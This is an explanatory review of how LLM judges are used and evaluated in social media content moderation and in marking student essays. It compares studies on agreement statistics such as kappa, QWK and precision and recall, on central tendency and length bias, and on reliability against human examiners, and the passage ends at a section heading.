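# LLM judges in content moderation and educational feedback: reliability, bias and human review

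## What an LLM judge is and how its reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to an instruction called a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, label or rank content against written criteria. Social media platforms use LLM judges to help decide whether posts break their rules, and schools and universities use or test them to mark student work and comment on it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that LLMs would give a second opinion on some content (reported in Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), university staff have begun to experiment with the same general-purpose models that students already ask to criticise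 their drafts.

An LLM judge's verdict may lead to a post being removed or decide a student's degree class, so it matters how often the judge is wrong and whether it tends to be too strict or too lenient. Several statistics measure this, and the same judge can look much more reliable on one than on another.

### From a post to a verdict

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested a range of models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and printed their prompt in full. The prompt first gives the model the role of an expert content moderator, followed by the platform's community guidelines and definitions of eleven labels. Nine labels cover kinds of harm, such as threats, rudeness and graphic media, one covers anything else unsafe, and one is for posts that need no action. The fullest version adds notes on the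 scope of each definition and its exceptions. For example, crude language about a situation does not count as rude unless it attacks a person or group. The prompt then presents the post's text and images and requires one label and a confidence from 1 to 5, in a format that another program can read.

That policy is about 3,000 words long, and Meta's is more than 26,000 by the same count. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave their models only a one-sentence definition of rudeness, the post, and an instruction to answer yes or no. In both studies the judge sees a single post without the surrounding conversation, which makes a label like "rude" harder to apply.

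The model may also return a probability. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up at Meta in which the prompt combines an instruction, a policy and the content. In the paper's example, the prompt also includes account details such as stated country and follower count. The model writes its reasoning and then a label, and the system reads the probability the model assigned to "violation". The post counts as a violation if that probability reaches a threshold, which engineers set using posts with known labels. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted posts, so the same model can moderate strictly or leniently depending on the threshold.

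A threshold works best when the judge is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the posts it gives a 70% probability of being violations, about 70% should be violations. Liu and colleagues found that the raw probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, because the model's reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it. One of their remedies is to sample several chains of reasoning for the same post and average the results.

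The platform decides how to act on a verdict. A moderation model that OpenAI released in October 2025 takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, "Developers decide how, if at all, to use those conclusions". A platform might remove the post, put a warning over it, or send it to a person. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* describes platforms that limit costs by sending easy cases to small, fast models and keeping the large ones for ambiguous content.

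### From an essay to a mark

Marking works in much the same way, with a rubric (the written criteria and score levels that a marker applies) in place of the policy. Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Their prompt tells the model to act as an experienced examiner at the institution and mark the submission from 0 to 100. Each version of the prompt includes the full rubric, a short list of grade boundaries or no rubric. Some versions also give the share of past work that fell in each grade band, or tell the model to judge each criterion separately before deciding on a mark.

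The answer contains a mark, a confidence level, and a probability for every mark the university allows. Between 60 and 69, all three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68. The researchers left the confidence level out of their analysis because it was uninformative.

A marking prompt can also be very short. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. They sent the model the question, the mark scheme and the student's answer with a one-line instruction to mark it, and attached an image if the answer was handwritten. The model returned one whole number. For a 40-mark creative writing task, that number combines the marks for content and organisation (out of 24) and technical accuracy (out of 16), so it doesn't show how many marks the model gave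 for each.

Summative marks count towards a student's result. Formative feedback is meant to help the student improve, and is often given on a draft that nobody has marked yet. The same model can produce both, but a student can ignore a poor comment or ask a teacher about it, whereas a wrong summative mark stands until someone overturns it. Researchers can compare one mark with another, but a useful comment has no single correct version, so the two need different evidence. The statistics below are for marks and labels.

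### Judging one item or comparing two

An LLM judge can score or label one item at a time, or it can judge pairwise, reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one or declaring a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. They also note that the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Thirty essays, for example, make 435 pairs. Either method can include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics, where a judge may otherwise accept a wrong solution.

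Moderation uses single-item judging almost by necessity, because whether a post breaks a rule does not depend on what other posts contain. Pairwise judging can rank essays, but a ranking does not show where the pass mark falls.

### How the practice arose

Automated essay scoring is decades older than LLMs. Early systems matched surface patterns, and later ones used neural networks trained on essays that people had already marked. Platforms have also used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since around 2016, according to Bernard. One of the best known, Google's Perspective API, scores a text between 0 and 1 on attributes such as toxicity and threat. Classifiers of this generation detected explicit slurs reasonably well but were poor at detecting sarcasm and coded language.

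They were also slow to change, because a new rule required new labelled examples and a retrained classifier. Good labels are expensive. Liu and colleagues write that expert reviewers at Meta need a couple of months of training and then produce a few hundred labels a week. With an LLM, the rule goes into the prompt, and editing the text changes the rule. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) call this approach *Policy-as-Prompt* in the title of their paper.

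The term "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to compare chatbots' answers. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The same paper named three biases that have shaped later research. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, which the paper calls verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text beyond what its quality warrants. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, though Zheng and colleagues could not determine from their data whether it existed. The study did not test judgements of student essays or reported posts, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of reliability on either.

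### Counting errors in moderation

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference, usually a human decision. It is a misleading measure in content moderation because violations are rare. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random, and human annotators judged only 2.7% of them to break the policy, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 97.3% accurate.

Separating the two kinds of error is more informative. A false positive is a permitted post that the judge flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of permitted posts that it does not flag. On the random posts, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the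 full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Applied to 1,000 posts with 27 violations, those rates give roughly these results:

| Judge | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 27 | 0 | 97.3% | 0 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 24 | 0 | 97.6% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18 | 9 | 15 | 97.6% | 0.59 |

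The last two rows have the same accuracy but would lead to very different platforms. When violations are rare, even a judge with high sensitivity and specificity can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. With both at 95%, it would catch about 26 of the 27 violations and wrongly flag about 49 permitted posts, so two out of three flags would be mistakes.

The final column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

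κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned verdicts at random, each at their usual rate. Gemini flags 33 posts in a thousand and the annotators flag 27, so they would agree on 94.2% of posts by chance. The observed agreement of 97.6% is 3.4 points above that, out of a possible 5.8, so kappa is 3.4/5.8, or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

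Raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance can differ widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges on the chatbot comparisons from the 2023 study and found that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. The correction for chance probably explains only part of this gap, because with two equally common verdicts it would reduce 85% only to 0.70. The raw figure also leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie. An agreement percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

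### Agreement between marks

Marks have an order, and a judge that gives 62 where the examiner gave 65 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives 40. Plain kappa treats both as misses. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of score levels, and i and j are the levels that the human and the judge assigned. Oᵢⱼ is how often that combination occurred, and Eᵢⱼ is how often it would occur by chance, given each rater's distribution of scores.

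Suppose a teacher and an LLM judge each score the same ten essays from 1 to 3. The table shows how many essays received each pair of scores, with the counts expected by chance in brackets. A cell's expected count is its row total times its column total, divided by ten.

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 1 | 2 (0.9) | 1 (1.2) | 0 (0.9) | 3 |
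| Teacher gives 2 | 1 (1.2) | 2 (1.6) | 1 (1.2) | 4 |
| Teacher gives 3 | 0 (0.9) | 1 (1.2) | 2 (0.9) | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

On a three-point scale, an exact match has weight 0, a score off by one level has weight ¼ and a score off by two levels has weight 1. The judge was off by one level on four essays, so the observed penalty is 4 × ¼ = 1. By chance, 4.8 essays would be off by one level and 1.8 would be off by two, for a penalty of 1.2 + 1.8 = 3. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Plain kappa on the same table is 0.39.

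A second judge matches the teacher on eight essays out of ten, but gives a 3 to one of the weakest and a 1 to one of the strongest. Its plain kappa is higher, at 0.70, but its QWK is lower, at 0.33. Which judge is better depends on whether a school would rather have many small errors or a few large ones, and QWK penalizes large errors much more heavily.

Fox and colleagues follow a common convention in which values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. These labels are rules of thumb and do not establish what level of agreement is safe for an exam.

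### Why agreement is not enough

Many studies report a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how closely they rank the work in the same order. Neither changes when every mark in one set is raised by the same amount.

If a human marks four essays 45, 55, 65 and 75, and a judge gives each one 10 marks fewer (35, 45, 55 and 65), the correlation between their marks is a perfect 1. But the number of essays at or above 60, the line for an upper second in a UK degree, falls from two to one, and the weakest essay drops from a Third to a fail. QWK is lower than the correlation because it penalises the shift, but only partly. If the five marks in use are counted as five levels, every essay is one level out and QWK is 0.71, which is conventionally called substantial agreement.

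This judge's harshness shows in its signed error, the average of judge minus human, which is −10. Signed error measures severity, a judge's tendency to score lower or higher than a reference across all items. A steady offset is easy to correct once measured. But signed error can miss other faults. A judge that gave the same essays 54, 58, 62 and 66 would have an average error of zero and again a perfect correlation, even though the best essay would lose its First and the worst would move up a class. This pattern, called central tendency, shows up in the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction, which is 6 marks here. Corsi and colleagues report rank correlation, QWK, absolute error and signed error side by side, and there is a good case for reporting all four.

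Reliability is how consistent verdicts are when the same item is judged again, by the same judge or another. Corsi and colleagues tested same-judge consistency by having each of three models mark 165 assignments five times. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated marks are identical, was 0.968 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.998 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.999 for Gemini 3 Flash. Few human examiners could repeat their own marks this closely. They ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the output.

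A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Validity is whether a verdict measures what it is meant to measure. As an extreme case, Norman and colleagues describe a pairwise judge that always chose the first answer, which would be perfectly consistent but worthless. They also found two models that scored above 0.95 on repeated judging but still had a severe position bias.

Conversely, a judge that is only inconsistent can look biased. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, account for this by sending each original prompt twice. They then subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when they alter something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. If 8% of verdicts flip after a swap and 3% flip on repetition, the swap accounts for about 5 percentage points.

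Even close agreement with human marks does not establish validity. Pre-LLM research reviewed by Corsi and colleagues found that automated scorers could match examiners while rewarding essay length and sophisticated vocabulary. Such a scorer will agree with examiners as long as good students also tend to write longer essays, but it will misgrade a student who writes a short, excellent answer or learns to pad.

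### When people disagree

Every statistic so far uses the human verdict as the correct answer, but human verdicts vary a good deal. Earlier research on UK psychology degrees, the field Corsi and colleagues studied, found correlations between first and second markers on compulsory units ranging from 0.47 to 0.93.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an extreme case. Five people marked 60 scripts, each made up of five short physics essays. Any two markers differed by only about 7 marks out of 100 on average, but the mean rank correlation between them was 0.054, so they barely agreed on which scripts were better. The researchers used the average of the five markers' scores as their reference. If an LLM judge failed to match that average, it might be a bad marker, or the human markers might have agreed too little for their average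 to be a reliable ranking.

The sensible benchmark is therefore the agreement between two humans on the same work. Fox and colleagues used this benchmark in a study where two examiners independently marked each of 32,534 answers. They compared a model's average QWK with the two examiners to the examiners' QWK with each other. For English, the examiners' QWK was 0.65 and the best model's average was 0.75, though this covered only eight questions.

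A model can agree with examiners more than they agree with each other without being a better judge of writing. Each examiner's mark combines a shared view of the essay with some personal noise. Comparing two examiners includes noise from both, while comparing an examiner with a very consistent model includes noise mainly from the examiner. In the simplest statistical model of marking, if two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65, marks with no noise would correlate with each examiner's at about 0.81, the square root of 0.65. QWK does not follow that rule exactly, but a model's QWK with an examiner can likewise exceed the QWK between two examiners, so matching the human figure is a minimum standard.

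Moderators disagree as well. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case, where at least two moderators had made opposite decisions. Nearly half of those involved a bot, so disputes purely between people account for about 7% of actions. This probably underestimates disagreement, because the actions covered 3.7 million comments, so most comments received only one decision. On the other hand, the communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so they may have had more disputes than others. To test LLMs, the researchers treated the last action in each case as the correct answer, which was practical but made the correct answer depend on who acted last.

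How much people disagree also depends on which posts they see. Two of the researchers behind the Bluesky test labelled all 4,000 posts independently and reached a kappa of 0.81. When two of the team chose the better decision on only the posts where two models had disagreed, their kappa was 0.27. Human labels are a reliable reference for easy posts, but much less so for the posts where a judge's quality would matter most. For rudeness, Chou and colleagues found that pairs of human moderators agreed on 83–92% of posts and that LLMs agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84–91%, so there is little basis for calling either side more accurate.

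Two recent statistical tests use this comparison to decide when an LLM may replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) requires the same people to have labelled every item, which seldom happens in moderation or exam marking. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items and several human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement is no worse than among the human labels alone. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, the LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. Passing shows that the LLM preserves what the human labels have in common, including any shared mistakes.

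## How closely models match human examiners

Two 2026 studies compared current LLMs with human examiners and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In May, *AI in University Assessment*, from the OpRaise research project led by the University of Cambridge, reported on three models tested on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. It concluded that none of the models was yet "good enough" to mark such work. In June, Fox and colleagues concluded from their GCSE benchmark that today's LLMs "work as a reliable second marker". The two teams used models of the same generation, so the difference probably lies in the students' work, the human marks or the way each team measured agreement.

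### Psychology essays at three universities

The OpRaise assignments were real coursework and exam answers that 125 students had submitted between 2022 and 2025 and later volunteered for research. Each had one official mark, which had gone through the university's usual moderation. Corsi and colleagues, who published the project's full analysis in October, used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then tested the models on the other 608. They also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average in which the more accurate models counted for more. This is how the combined marks compared with the official ones:

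| University | Same degree band | QWK | Rank correlation | Typical error (marks) | Typical error if every essay got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Met | 35% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. The last column shows the error from giving every essay its university's average mark. The May report covers all 761 assignments and has almost the same figures, with a QWK of 0.33 for Manchester Met.

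The models improved on that imaginary marker at Cambridge, but hardly at all elsewhere. At Nottingham, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used alone, each had a typical error of 7.6, which is worse than giving everyone the average. At Manchester Met, 36% of the essays had official marks in the 60s, so a marker who gave every student an upper second would have matched the degree band slightly more often than the three models combined. The models did rank the essays better than chance, which a constant mark cannot do.

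No model was best at every university. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three at Cambridge (0.61) and the lowest at Manchester Met (0.28), where Claude did best. A university that chose a model based on another university's results could easily choose the wrong one.

It is unclear why the models did so much better at Cambridge. The October analysis found that the mix of grades explains little of the gap, accounting for only about 12% of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Met. Among essays with official marks in the 60s, the combined marks were off by an average of 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the press release for the May report, had suggested that Cambridge students had the narrowest range of grades, which would suit models that rarely give extreme marks,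 but the October analysis found that Nottingham had the narrowest range.

The Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams, the Manchester Met essays came from coursework, and Nottingham supplied both. The universities also differ in their students, assignments and marking habits, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Middling marks

All three models showed a strong tendency to mark towards the middle of the scale (central tendency). The standard deviation of their marks was 46–83% of that of the official marks, depending on the model and university. On average, the models' marks were only 1.7 too low for essays that examiners had placed between 60 and 64, but 11.6 too high for essays below 50 and 11.9 too low for Firsts. When examiners put two essays 10 marks apart, the models put them about 3 marks apart.

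Some of this would happen with any second marker. The essays an examiner marks highest include some that the examiner happened to overrate, so a colleague would tend to give the whole group lower marks. The narrow spread of the models' marks is better evidence of central tendency, because chance errors in the official marks explain only part of it.

A narrow spread lowers QWK even when a model ranks essays well. If the weights are squared differences in marks, the formula for QWK simplifies to:

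QWK = 2rs / (1 + s² + d²)

Here r is Pearson's correlation between the model's and examiners' marks, s is the model's spread divided by the examiners' spread, and d is the average difference between the model's and examiners' marks, measured in units of the examiners' spread. If a model's marks have a perfect linear relationship with the examiners' (r = 1) and the same average (d = 0), but half the spread (s = ½), its QWK is 0.8.

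Stretching a model's marks to match the examiners' spread would be an easy fix only if the two sets of marks correlated perfectly. Real models' correlations are well below 1, so stretching also enlarges their errors. Corsi and colleagues tried stretch factors between 1.4 and 2.1, depending on the university. Compared with correcting only the models' average harshness, stretching the combined marks raised QWK by 0.04 but increased the average error by more than a mark.

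This trade-off arises because squared error is lowest when s equals r, so a marker who is unsure and wants to keep squared errors small should use a narrower range. The researchers chose each model's prompt by its squared error, which may have favoured cautious marking. The marks may therefore have bunched largely because the models could not tell strong psychology essays from weak ones well enough to justify extreme marks.

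Prompting did not solve the problem either, though giving the models the share of past work in each grade band reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini 3 Flash by about half a mark. Adding an instruction to avoid bunching marks in the middle did not improve any of the models and made Claude less accurate.

Combining the models did not help either, as the combined marks were no more accurate than those of the best single model at each university. Averaging several markers helps when their mistakes are independent, but all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected from independent errors. A second LLM used to check the first would therefore often make the same mistake. The three models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the examiners.

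These were stable errors, too. In the repeat-marking test, 87–99% of the essays stayed in the same degree band, depending on the model.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger bunching. The Cardiff-led team had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They tried four set-ups: the rubric alone, the rubric with all the essays in one long chat, a version that added human marks as examples, and a version that added both human marks and the marker's feedback.

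A statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that the human marker gave 50, and about 67 to an essay given 80. For individual essays, ChatGPT's overall mark ranged from 24 marks below the human's to 21 above. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports a larger gap of 40 marks "at the individual essay level", but on a single criterion.

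The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. Only one academic marked each essay, and the researchers picked essays to cover a wide range of those marks. Some essays with extreme marks will have had an unusually harsh or generous marker, and any second marker would tend to mark those closer to the middle. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a difference of one mark where the human gave thirty.

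The OpRaise models' scores were 1 to 4 marks too low on average, while ChatGPT's average in the Cardiff study ranged from 3.6 marks too low to 7.3 too high, depending on the version and set-up. Central tendency appeared in every case, so it seems to be a more general fault than harshness or generosity.

Kay and colleagues suspect that rubrics contribute to the bunching of marks, because they often separate the top levels with words like "excellent" and "outstanding", which an experienced marker can interpret but a model may not be able to. Rubrics can't be the whole cause, because the prompts that worked best for Claude and Gemini in the OpRaise study contained no rubric, and both models still bunched their marks.

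In the Cardiff study, showing models human marks as examples brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Examples can also make a model look much better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, researchers at Durham University showed five models a range of essay scripts with their marks. The average error of the models' combined marks fell from 13.4 to 3.2, less than half the usual difference between two human markers. Although the models had learned roughly what marks to give, their rank correlation with the human average stayed close to zero, so they still could not tell which essays should get higher marks.

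### GCSE answers with two examiners

Fox and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with an average QWK of 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the two examiners. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best in maths, at 0.86 compared with the examiners' 0.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best across biology, chemistry and physics, at 0.74 compared with 0.69. Smaller and cheaper models often did about as well, and marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120.

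These figures suggest that models can avoid strong central tendency. By the formula above, a model whose marks were half as spread out as the examiners' would need a correlation of at least 0.94 with them to reach a QWK of 0.75. That is implausible when the examiners' agreement with each other is only 0.65, so GPT-5.5 must have used much more of the mark range than the OpRaise models typically did.

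There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. All three authors work for Medly AI, which supplied the answers from its own mock exams and may benefit from a finding that LLMs can mark. The company has released part of the data, so others can check some of the work. The English result rests on 899 answers to eight questions. The 95% confidence interval for the model's lead over the second examiner is 0.04 to 0.14, but eight questions are a small sample of those an English exam might include. The published lead is also for the best model in each subject, chosen after the results were known, which tends to overstate the lead.

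These limitations don't justify dismissing the study. Most of the models reached the examiners' level in science and maths, and models of all sizes did so in English. The study also used real students' answers, marked by qualified examiners.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because the teams had different human marks to compare with. Fox and colleagues had a second examiner for every answer. The OpRaise team had only one official mark per essay, so it took its human benchmark from older research on psychology marking, which gave a range of 0.47 to 0.93. At Manchester Met, the models' rank correlations with the official marks were between 0.34 and 0.43. Claude came close to the standard of a second examiner if two examiners there would have agreed at only 0.47, but fell far short if they would have agreed at 0.80. Nobody measured how closely examiners there agreed,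 so the GCSE test of success cannot be applied to the OpRaise essays.

Noisy human marks are unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Even if two examiners correlate at only 0.47, the bottom of the published range, a marker with no noise could reach a correlation of about 0.69 with each of them (the square root of 0.47). The models could therefore have matched the examiners much more closely than they did.

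QWK also depends on how much the students' work varies. The combined OpRaise marks had a mean absolute error of 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, largely because Nottingham's marks were closer together. Fox and colleagues sampled answers across the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK for models and examiners alike. Their 0.75 is therefore not directly comparable with Nottingham's 0.42, although their comparison between models and examiners still holds. Manchester Met does not fit this explanation, because it had the widest spread of marks but the lowest QWK.

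The studies also grouped answers differently. The GCSE team calculated QWK separately for each question, so each calculation covered answers to the same task under the same mark scheme. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to questions with more marks. The OpRaise figures pool each university's essays across many assignments and modules. If one module's staff mark more strictly than another's, a model that ranks the essays perfectly within each module will still look inaccurate across the university.

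Agreement on single questions is also a poor guide to a student's final grade. Random errors partly cancel out over a whole paper, but consistent harshness adds up. Fox and colleagues found that the models' English scores agreed with examiners' scores to a similar degree but differed in harshness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 26B the strictest.

How closely a model matches human examiners probably depends most on the task and its mark scheme. A GCSE maths scheme awards one mark for a correct method and another for the answer 42. Even the scheme for creative writing is fairly specific, with 16 of its 40 marks for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation, which are visible on the page. The mark for a psychology essay depends more on whether the argument is sound and the evidence well chosen, and a university rubric describes these in general terms. In the OpRaise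 study, giving the models the full rubric improved none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

The Durham physics study supports this explanation because it tested the same five models on different kinds of work. On 1,151 structured GCSE, A-level and textbook questions, the models' rank correlations with human markers were between 0.72 and 0.85, rising to 0.82–0.89 when the prompt included the correct solution. On essays, no model's correlation was distinguishable from zero. The kind of work may not explain the whole difference, however. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to the structured questions, and its mistakes may be easier to mark than students'. The essay markers also barely agreed with each other, so the models had little consistent human ranking to match.

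The same study shows how heavily the models relied on the solution they were given. The average error of their combined marks was 13% of the available marks without a solution, 8% with the correct one and 32% with a deliberately wrong one. With the wrong solution, in some cases all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. A good mark scheme may explain much of the models' success on GCSE questions, but an error in the scheme would affect every student who answered correctly.

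Differences between the students could also affect how closely models match examiners. Sixteen-year-olds sitting mock exams and undergraduates writing psychology essays produce different work, and the OpRaise results vary a great deal even between universities. But the cohorts also differ in task, mark scheme and examiners, so these studies can't show how much of the effect comes from the students.

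The choice of model and prompt is the weakest explanation. GPT-5.5 is only one version on from GPT-5.4, and the GCSE team ran its models at their lowest reasoning setting with a one-line instruction, while the OpRaise team put far more effort into its prompts. Across the 27 versions, the typical error varied by 3.3 marks for Gemini, 1.2 for Claude and 0.7 for GPT-5.4, and the published results already use the best version for each model. A direct test would be to have a second examiner mark the OpRaise essays independently, then compare both examiners' marks with the models' marks for each assignment.

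### What other studies found

Studies vary widely in how closely they find that models match human examiners. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found reported quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values from 0.00 to 0.97. They call agreement "highly context-dependent". The revised version of the review gives no overall average because the studies used different statistics and some published only their best result.

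Many of the values fall below 0.70, a threshold that researchers at the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, recommended for automated scoring in 2012. The values for the combined OpRaise marks are below it at all three universities. Agreement between the GCSE examiners in English and science is also below it, so a fixed threshold can be higher than the agreement human examiners reach with each other.

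The review has little evidence on current models or university coursework. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. Fifty-five studies used writing tasks from language learning, and only seven used essays written to show knowledge of a subject, which is the main purpose of most university essays.

Li and colleagues noticed that studies using standard public datasets tended to report higher agreement. But Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found low agreement on the best known of these datasets, a collection of American school essays called ASAP. They tested three GPT models and three of Meta's Llama models on 3,352 of its essays. The two human raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, and no model exceeded 0.30 with either of them. On 1,917 essays by university students learning English, the best model reached 0.34.

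The models' correlations with human raters were higher than their QWK. On one ASAP task, Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater but a QWK of 0.30, so it ranked the essays moderately well, but its agreement was much lower because the level or spread of its scores differed from the rater's. The models also scored weak essays too high and strong essays too low, as in the OpRaise and Cardiff studies.

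Newer models were not reliably better. On the same task, Llama 2 had a QWK of 0.28 and Llama 4 Scout 0.15. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5 mini, a small model, so the results are weak evidence about the larger models universities might use now. The researchers also relied mainly on one prompt. Adding two marked examples helped only sometimes.

Mathew and colleagues then examined whether the models' scores were consistent with the short explanations the models wrote for them. A separate program picked out sentences in the explanations about qualities such as organisation or grammar and classified them as praise or criticism. Essays with high scores generally received more praise and less criticism, most clearly among the English learners' essays.

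In an analysis of one ASAP task, praise for ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's scores, while criticism of spelling, style and organisation best predicted GPT-3.5's. Two models could therefore give the same score for different reasons.

The match between scores and feedback is weaker evidence that LLMs can reliably support essay scoring than the researchers take it to be. The same model wrote the score and the explanation in one reply, so they would tend to agree even if both were wrong. A student who gets too low a mark may find the error harder to spot if the feedback lists faults that fit the mark than if it contradicts the mark.

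### Essay length

OpRaise reported in May that its models gave higher marks to longer essays, and that language features had little connection with human marks. Mathew and colleagues found that LLMs scored short, underdeveloped essays too generously. Both results can be true of the same model, since it can mark short essays too generously and still give longer ones higher marks.

A model's marks can rise with essay length, as OpRaise found, and still be higher than examiners' marks for short essays, as Mathew and colleagues found. OpRaise looked at how the model's marks change with length, while Mathew and colleagues looked at how they differ from human marks. Suppose examiners give 40, 60 and 80 to essays of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 words, and a model gives them 52, 60 and 68. The model's marks rise with length, but it gives the shortest essay 12 marks more than the examiners do.

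Central tendency alone could produce this pattern. In one ASAP task, human scores rise substantially with length, so the short essays are mostly weak. A model that gives weak essays too many marks will be too generous to short essays, even if length has no effect on its scoring.

The October analysis by Corsi and colleagues also qualifies the May findings. They grouped 33 measurements of each essay, such as word count, range of vocabulary and sentence length, into six broader features. A combination of length and information density was the strongest predictor of both the models' marks and the human examiners' marks. Sentence complexity predicted only the models' marks, so it is more likely than length to be something that models reward and examiners do not.

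Together, the six features and the university explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined model marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging three models removes some of their individual noise, which makes the combined marks easier to predict, but the same factors still explained 32–37% of the variation in each model's own marks. Noise in the single human mark may account for some of the remaining difference.

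Correlations like these cannot show how length itself affects a mark. Longer essays usually contain more evidence and more developed arguments, and their writers may have known more or worked harder, so a model that judged only the quality of the argument would still give longer essays higher marks on average.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen an essay without adding anything of value and see whether the model's mark changes, as in padding experiments. Comparing only essays with the same human mark is not enough. Human marks are noisy, so among essays that all received 62, the longer ones may really be slightly better. Examiners may also reward length themselves, in which case matching essays by their marks would hide the same bias in the model.

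## How closely models match human moderation labels

In moderation tests, the model usually has to decide whether a post breaks a rule, which is a simpler task than marking an essay. Its agreement with human labels still varies widely between tests. Agreement depends on the model, the share of test posts that are violations, and whether the people who labelled the posts followed the same rule as the model.

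### False alarms and misses

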